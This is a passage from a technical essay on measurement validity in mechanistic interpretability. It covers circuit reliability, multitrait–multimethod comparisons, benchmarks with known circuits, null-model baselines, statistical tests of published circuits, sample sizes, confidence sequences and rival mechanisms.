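Méloux and colleagues take the difference between the columns as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But a newly generated dataset is also a new sample, so sampling noise should affect it too. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's output differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. The experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the number of prompts, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

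The choice of method changed the circuit even when the data stayed the same. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one version of EAP-IG returned 20 edges and another returned five. They shared one edge out of 24 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.042, yet both circuits matched the full model's output on about 90% of prompts. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all five edges of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.25. Plain EAP returned 12 edges, nine of which were also in the 20-edge circuit.

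Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small meets this threshold. It scores 1.00, but the circuit appears to consist of one edge, so the result is not very informative.

Mechanistic Validity treats reliability as a precondition for causal inference. This requirement is reasonable for a claim that lists every edge in a circuit, but too strict for a claim about one large effect. The Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so losing a trivial edge counts as much as losing the edge from a name mover to the logits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core may remain while the minor edges change. When they varied several settings at once on the greater-than task, the 330 resulting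 circuits included 464 different edges in total, but a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Two behaviours and two methods

Even when a method finds the same circuit repeatedly, the result may reflect the method's biases. Psychologists have this problem with questionnaires. If some people tend to agree with every statement, their scores for anxiety and sociability may correlate because of that tendency rather than because the traits are related. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and arranging the correlations in a multitrait–multimethod matrix.

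For circuits, the traits can be behaviours. The matrix below uses invented Jaccard overlaps for IOI and greater-than. One method is patching. The other involves no intervention and selects an edge when the sending component's output resembles the receiving component's input.

| | IOI, patching | Greater-than, patching | IOI, similarity | Greater-than, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, patching | 0.80 | | | |
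| Greater-than, patching | 0.30 | 0.75 | | |
| IOI, similarity | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.85 | |
| Greater-than, similarity | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The diagonal shows how closely each method reproduces its own circuit on new samples of prompts. The two methods' circuits overlap by 0.55 on IOI and 0.50 on greater-than, which is evidence of convergent validity. Circuits for different behaviours overlap less, by 0.30 and 0.35 when the same method finds both and by 0.10 and 0.12 when different methods do. These lower values are evidence of discriminant validity, because they show that the methods do not return nearly the same circuit for every behaviour.

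If the two patching circuits overlapped by 0.65 instead of 0.30, GPT-2 Small might use the same components for both tasks, or patching might favour certain edges regardless of the task. Shared components should also make the patching circuit for one behaviour overlap substantially with the similarity circuit for the other. If those overlaps stayed near 0.10, a bias in patching would be the more likely explanation.

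This question arises for head 9.9. Its direct connection to the logits appeared in 84% of Méloux and colleagues' 330 circuits for the greater-than task, where the answer is a year rather than a name. The head may do more than move names, as the experiment on random repeated tokens suggested. But all of these circuits came from EAP and its variants, which may favour components with a strong direct effect on the output. A method that works differently would help decide between these explanations.

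Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, describe a failure of discriminant validity in a test of how models add two-digit numbers. They looked for a variable that records whether the ones digits produce a carry. The sum 17 + 75 = 92 involves a carry and 11 + 71 = 82 does not, so moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 92 to 82. DAS seemed to find this variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 when the pairs of sums differed only in the carry. But in such pairs the carry also determines the tens digit of the answer, so patching that digit would have the same effect. On random pairs, where the carry does not determine the tens digit, DAS failed to find the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit in the earlier pairs.

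Disagreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret as agreement. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because of the methods they used. When two methods disagree, researchers should therefore check whether both estimate the same quantity before concluding that one is wrong.

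### Methods that share their errors

EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching do not provide independent evidence, because they usually start from the same contrast prompts and outcome measure, and all three score each edge separately. They will therefore all miss information that the contrast prompts leave unchanged, and can all underrate edges that have backups.

Suppose that 60% of the variance in each patching method's scores reflects true importance, 20% is error that patching methods share, and 20% is error specific to that method. Two patching methods would then correlate at 0.80, while a patching method and an equally accurate method with unrelated errors would correlate at only 0.60. The difference comes entirely from shared error, so the higher correlation is not stronger evidence that the scores are accurate. The shared error would also recur in a retest with the same kind of contrast prompt,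 so patching's reliability would overstate its accuracy.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could fail in different ways. The similarity method in the invented matrix resembles a real one, information flow routes, which uses neither contrast prompts nor interventions. If the similarity method agrees with patching, the shared result therefore deserves more confidence. But information flow routes was among the less accurate methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, so a disagreement may only mean that the similarity method is wrong.

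### Calibrating on networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can detect an error that all their methods share by testing the methods on a network whose mechanism they already know and comparing each result with that mechanism. Checking only whether the methods agree would not reveal the error.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler used to make Miller and colleagues' test networks. The network that computes the proportion of "x" characters has four layers, alternating between attention and MLPs. The first MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and the second attention layer averages these marks over the characters so far. For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The other two layers do nothing, so a method is wrong if it includes either of them in the circuit.

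Unlike trained networks, these have mostly zero weights and activations, and each variable has separate directions in the residual stream. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary transformers to contain chosen circuits. During training, they ran interchange interventions and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the output the circuit should give. Components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so they also swapped values there and penalised any change. Their collection has 86 networks, including one with a simplified IOI circuit consisting of a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover.

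In tests on 16 of these networks, ACDC, which removes edges one by one, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. EAP-IG came close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. Circuit searches on these networks also behaved more like searches on normally trained networks than searches on Tracr's models did.

Built-in circuits may still not resemble learned ones. Gupta and colleagues note that each network does only one task and so has too few features to show superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Training also discourages self-repair, because the output has to change when the experimenter swaps the name mover's value, and a backup head that restored the old answer would be penalized. A network without backup heads cannot show how well a method handles those in the natural IOI circuit. A method's failure on a built-in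 circuit therefore needs an explanation, but success there is weaker evidence that the method will succeed on GPT-2 Small.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on both kinds of network. Following Gupta and colleagues' approach, they trained their own network to implement a simplified IOI circuit, and they scored each method by its AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

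For natural models, with no known answer, they built circuits that contained between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They measured the faithfulness of each circuit on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across all sizes, so 0 is the best score. The results for IOI were:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
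|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 Small and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once. But too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5, and it was 0.28. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores may contain useful information about which edges matter but rank them in the wrong order, perhaps because important edges had negative effects.

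Success on the known circuit did not predict success on the natural models. Information flow routes and one version of EAP-IG both scored 0.71 on the known circuit, but their distances on GPT-2 Small were 0.42 and 0.03. Either the known circuit is unlike the natural one, or a circuit can be faithful without containing the right edges. We can't tell which from one small network. Three sets of random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths on this network mean little.

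The distance also measures small circuits poorly. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range, so a method that recovered nothing at those sizes would lose only about 0.01. Researchers who want a compact explanation should check faithfulness at the size they plan to report.

Mueller and colleagues also tested methods for locating variables, such as the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over layers, DAS had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 77%, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected SAE features. DAS learns from the proposed algorithm, which gives it an advantage, but this doesn't explain why SAE features did worse than neurons. For IOI, the best assignment of whole S-inhibition heads placed the position signal in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the identity signal in head 8.10, although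 directions within the heads separated the two signals better.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition on the benchmark improved their circuits by combining several methods and by removing components with unstable effects. Test theory would predict both gains, since averaging cancels unrelated errors. Entrants also became much better at locating variables when they used non-linear methods. These non-linear results need to be compared with results from untrained networks, because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can score well there too.

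### Where test theory fits poorly

Reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. If errors have a variance of 25, the reliability is 0.80 in a group whose true scores have a variance of 100, but 0.50 in a more uniform group whose true scores have a variance of 25. A circuit study often has only one model, so there is no spread of true scores between models.

Researchers can treat the heads or edges as the test-takers, as in the split-half example, but the result then depends on which ones they include. Most edges have almost no effect, so a few large effects can produce a high correlation even if the method ranks all the other edges at random. Training the same architecture many times would provide a population of models, but head 9.9 in one training run need not correspond to head 9.9 in another, so researchers would first have to decide which heads to match.

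Test theory also assumes that a true score is a quantity, whereas a circuit is a structure. Suppose half of all bootstrap samples give a route from head A through head B to the output, and the other half give a route from A through head C. The two circuits share no edges, so their overlap is 0, even if B and C perform the same function. Keeping only edges that appear in more than half of the samples would leave an empty circuit, while keeping those that appear in at least half would combine both routes into a circuit that no single search found. The attenuation formula cannot correct a Jaccard overlap because it applies to correlations between scores. Researchers can use it on the importance scores from which they build a circuit, but they still need to show how often each complete route appears.

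## Null models and statistical error

A measurement can be repeatable and agree with other methods without reflecting anything the network has learned. To check for this, researchers run the whole analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the supposed mechanism. If the null model gives much the same result, the original finding is not evidence for the mechanism.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

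In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis found voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. A test at the 5% level finds an effect in about one of every 20 cases where none exists, so a researcher who tests 10,000 inactive voxels should expect about 500 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 for 10,000 voxels and keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. A researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small without a correction should expect about seven to appear significant by chance, even if none has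 an effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the main components of each layer's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, though they would probably not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicts sentiment better than chance, and that result may remain after correction, because even a random network gives each word its own vector and words such as "awful" predict a negative review.

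Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a probe. In a second experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves. The gain over the random copies is a better measure of what training added than the gain over guessing.

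A third experiment tested how well probes could predict the coordinates of named places from Pythia-160M's representations. A probe on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the randomised ones, so some of the geographical structure came from training in those layers.

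### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on what the underlying network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each:

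- One had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- Another was the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- The third had the model's original weights from before training.

They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, so no token had a consistent embedding.

For 100 features from each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description from passages that activated the feature. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted the description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained one-layer transformers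 from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the randomised models most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, and any network that gives "Tuesday" a consistent vector can have such a feature. The SAE's features may even accurately reflect the random network, since random layers can preserve patterns in the text. A high score is evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the network learned to compute that feature.

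Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this up by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one baseline they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine when each feature activates. A third baseline let the directions move, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. They report these scores for SAEs on real language models:

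| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random. In the third, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, and the rest of the SAE trained normally. The comparison is strong evidence that these scores cannot be used to validate an SAE's directions, but weaker evidence that training achieves nothing.

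A test with known features supports the first conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, which Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%.

### Choosing a null model

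Each null model keeps some properties of the original system and destroys others, so each helps to answer a different question.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | Would an untrained network give this result? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
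| One re-initialised block of layers | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on the particular neurons or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of each label | Could the method fit arbitrary labels as well? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the number of edges | Would any circuit of this size do as well? |

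Some null models are uninformative for some methods. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of an unrestricted linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate with them. Comparison with a fully randomised network may also be too weak a test. A randomly initialised network cannot do the IOI task, so a real circuit should be more faithful than any found there, although Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored perfectly even on such networks.

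To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher runs the same analysis on B random draws from the null and calculates:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained model scores 85% and probes on 20 randomised models all score lower. If the trained model were another draw from the null, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it would come first one time in 21. The p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, which means 20 draws are enough to reach p below 0.05. If one randomised model had scored 86%, p would be 2/21, or 0.095.

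A researcher who runs many tests needs more draws. For 144 heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and p cannot get that low with fewer than 2,879 draws. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. If the randomised models all score between 84.0% and 84.2%, a trained model's score of 84.5% may be a statistically significant improvement but too small to be useful, so researchers should report the gain as well.

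### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied formal tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two were Tracr circuits with known mechanisms, and two were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The other two, from small attention-only transformers, were an induction circuit and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

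Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from them.

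| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix states that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

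The IOI circuit failed the equivalence test because it did better than GPT-2 Small on only 24% of prompts, and the test required between 40% and 60%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. But they replaced the edges' values with resampled ones and did not distinguish token positions, and both choices had lowered the circuit's score in Miller and colleagues' experiments. The failure may therefore partly reflect the method of ablation.

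The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also weak evidence. To pass, a circuit only has to avoid a statistically significant result, which is easier with less data. The measured dependence was 0.001 for both the induction and IOI circuits, but the induction circuit passed with p = 0.669 and the IOI circuit failed with p = 0.01. The induction dataset contained only 40 sequences, which may explain the different results, although the dependence values may not be comparable across tasks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the independence and equivalence tests miss a real difference.

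Two easier tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. All four natural circuits were more faithful than most random circuits. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, this held even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. But even random circuits that large can be easy to beat. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Beating random circuits therefore shows that a circuit contains edges the task needs, but not that it contains few unnecessary ones.

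In the second easier test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it, but the docstring circuit failed when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and greater-than, replacing every edge in the model with resampled values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

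Later researchers have taken up parts of this approach. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it the closest existing example of the testing the paper recommends, and extends such tests to probes. Khadka uses a simpler version, comparing learned circuits with random ones of the same size.

### How many tests are enough

Even a result that clearly beats a null model comes from a limited sample of prompts and interventions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size for any score between 0 and 1, provided that the tests are independent draws from the population of interest:

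n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The half-width of the confidence interval is ε, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true mean. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 requires 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8 tests, which rounds up to 738. A half-width of 0.01 requires 3.689 / 0.0002 = 18,445 tests, because an interval one-fifth as wide needs 25 times as many.

If an interchange intervention succeeds in 90% of 738 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. The interval is wide because the inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. The usual normal approximation would give 90% plus or minus about 2.2 percentage points, but it is less reliable in small samples.

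To estimate the effects of all 144 heads to within 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, a researcher needs 1,732 tests per head, only 2.3 times as many as estimating one head alone would require.

### Stopping early

These intervals are valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Researchers often look at the results after 100 prompts, continue if the results are unclear, and stop when they look good. Each look is another chance for random variation to produce an interval that misses the true value. If ten looks were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Successive looks share data, so the real chance is lower, but it rises with more looks and approaches 100% if the checking never ends.

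*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one contains the true mean. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with 3.04% for the first interval, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third, and so on. The researcher can then stop at any time, but the intervals are wider. After 738 tests, the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05.

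A second version, which Asiaee calls a betting sequence, is much narrower when scores vary little. A hypothetical gambler bets on each new score against a proposed value of the mean. If that value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The confidence interval consists of the values against which the gambler has not yet reached that multiple. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches it quickly against wrong values, and the interval shrinks.

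Asiaee tested both versions on IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small by restoring a circuit's heads on contrast prompts and measuring patching recovery. The table shows how many tests it took, up to a limit of 2,000, to establish that mean recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Mean recovery | At least 0.90, simple sequence | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
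| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the half-widths were about 0.070 for the simple sequence and 0.005 for the betting version. Both versions kept their stated accuracy when Asiaee checked simulated results on an image classifier after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value.

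The IOI recovery scores are precise, but they provide little evidence about which circuit is right. Three name movers alone recover 96%, because restoring a head also restores the information it received from earlier heads. Asiaee also clips each score to between 0 and 1, as the method requires, so a patch that recovers 150% of the logit difference scores the same as one that recovers 100%. This hides the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee states that the method does not establish whether the metric captures the mechanism.

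The method also lets researchers concentrate their tests on likely failures. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the target population but causes most of the failures. If researchers use it in 37% of their tests, a simple average will understate the circuit's fidelity. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each of those results by 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, and each of the others by 0.90/0.63, or about 1.43. In Asiaee's experiments on the image classifier, concentrating on likely failures did not usually reduce the number of tests needed to confirm high fidelity.

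### Predictions made in advance

A confidence sequence remains valid when a researcher uses the data to decide when to stop collecting more, but not when they use the same data to choose the hypothesis. If a researcher runs independent tests of 15 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 54%. A paper that reports only the hypothesis that passed will look convincing. Pre-registration makes this selection visible, because the researcher records the hypotheses, measures and thresholds before collecting the test data.

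Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* describes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher first uses the proposed mechanism to make a prediction about models not used to develop it. The researcher then intervenes at several doses, with controls, and finally tests whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

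Bugaud applied the procedure to a proposed mechanism in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. On 300 fresh models, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At a cut-off chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0% of the positive cases. The interventions had the predicted effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

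Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds. Reporting the failures makes the successes more credible, because it shows that the thresholds could reject a hypothesis. But the procedure is much easier to apply to small recurrent networks than to large language models, since few researchers could train 300 large models.

### Prompts, seeds and models

Bugaud samples models, whereas most circuit studies sample prompts and run them on one model. Ten thousand prompts can give a precise estimate for GPT-2 Small, but they provide only one observation about language models in general. Counting each prompt as a separate observation of language models would be what biologists call pseudoreplication, as when a researcher records 1,000 neurons in one animal and treats them as 1,000 animals.

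Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between prompts within a model with a standard deviation of 0.30. A researcher wants the average over all training runs:

standard error = √(0.10² / number of models + 0.30² / total number of prompts)

A study of one model on 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.100, almost all of it from the choice of model. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each reduces the error to 0.033 with a tenth as many prompts in total. The standard error estimated from the first study's data would be only 0.003, because variation between models can't be estimated from a single model.

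Prompts can also be grouped by template, so the number of templates may matter more than the number of sentences for a claim about other phrasings of the IOI task.

The same problem can be easy to miss when a paper reports several "seeds", because the word may refer to the random starting point of a circuit search, an SAE or the language model. Repeating a search with 100 seeds on one model shows how much the search varies, while retraining the model with a new seed produces another model. The 100 random copies of BERT provide many draws from the null, but the experiment compares them with only one trained BERT. A significant result would show that this BERT differs from random networks, but a claim about trained networks in general would require testing several. A claim about GPT-2 Small alone requires no other models.

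## Ruling out rival mechanisms and testing new conditions

Two circuits proposed for the same behaviour can each outperform a null model, replicate across samples and have a narrow confidence interval. To choose between them, researchers need an experiment for which the two circuits predict different results.

### Two routes to one answer

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The model therefore has two routes from input to output, and either alone is enough.

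The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both nodes, and neither. To run a circuit by itself, the experimenter sets every node outside it to 0, so interventions on those nodes don't affect its prediction.

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
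| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two ordinary inputs, every circuit except the empty one is perfectly faithful. A alone and B alone tie for the smallest faithful circuit. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

Intervening on one node at a time separates the candidates. When X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model under both interventions, and the minimality criterion had ruled out that circuit. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each node would have if X were 1. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also detect the missing node.

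Researchers can easily see which interventions to try in this model. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only on some inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will tell the routes apart.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, where the data place too few constraints on a flexible class of explanations. For example, many different probes may predict the same labels from the same activations. Restricting the class addresses this, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity.

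An overdetermined system contains several causes that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in the model with two routes. Researchers can address this by testing the system further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and SAEs, and overdetermination mainly with ablation, circuit searches and interchange interventions, but the division is not strict. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps are part of an interventional method, yet their problem is that they are too flexible. Swapping more activations would not help unless researchers also limited that flexibility.

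### Searching every circuit in a small network

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, so it is hard to find out how many rival mechanisms a typical network contains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

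They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every way of labelling the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 labellings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00, including some for each algorithm.

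As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment.

These counts exaggerate the variety of explanations, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The 85 circuits only had to match the network's outputs, so interventions like those on A and B might eliminate many of them. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence because they passed an interventional test. But XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model uses the same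 weights for far more tasks, which may reduce the number further.

Their evidence about larger networks is thin. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, but those layers were only three neurons wide, and the search did not cover the two 128-neuron layers before them. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

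### Realism, simplicity and usefulness

A realist can answer that there is a fact about how a network works, even if several descriptions fit the evidence so far. This is true of the model with two routes, where further interventions reveal both. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability most, because they want to recover the true algorithm and not just one that fits. The XOR network is a harder case for them, since two algorithms reached perfect IIA. Either that test is too weak, or the network implements both algorithms and looking for a single true one is a mistake.

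Another answer is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have developed criteria for mechanistic interpretability based on simplicity and other explanatory virtues. Preferring simplicity is a reasonable defence against an overly flexible probe or map, but it works less well when the network really is redundant. In the model with two routes, it favours either incomplete circuit over the complete one. In a real example, Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit for IOI was smaller and more faithful than their main circuit but did worse on most tests of completeness. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

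Pragmatists argue that researchers can use either of two accounts that predict behaviour equally well. This holds for predicting the output from the input, where A alone and B alone are equally good, but not for switching the behaviour off. An engineer who believes in the circuit with A alone will disable A, and the model will still produce the behaviour through B.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more careful version, in which researchers judge their methods by success on practical tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task supports a conclusion about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes built on SAE features that fail on new kinds of data. A pragmatist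 can accept this objection and test each account under the conditions in which people will use it.

### What it costs to establish a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many interventions that takes. Their answer depends on the information distance D*. This is the average amount of evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false, when the experimenter chooses the best mix of interventions. The minimum cost is:

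expected number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a distance of 0.01 per trial requires at least 300 trials. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, ordinary inputs provide no evidence that the two-route model uses B as well as A.

The number of evaluations needed to show that a score exceeds a threshold grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. Suppose the claim is that some set of heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. If the best set succeeds on 92% instead of 94%, the gap halves and the test needs roughly four times as many evaluations.

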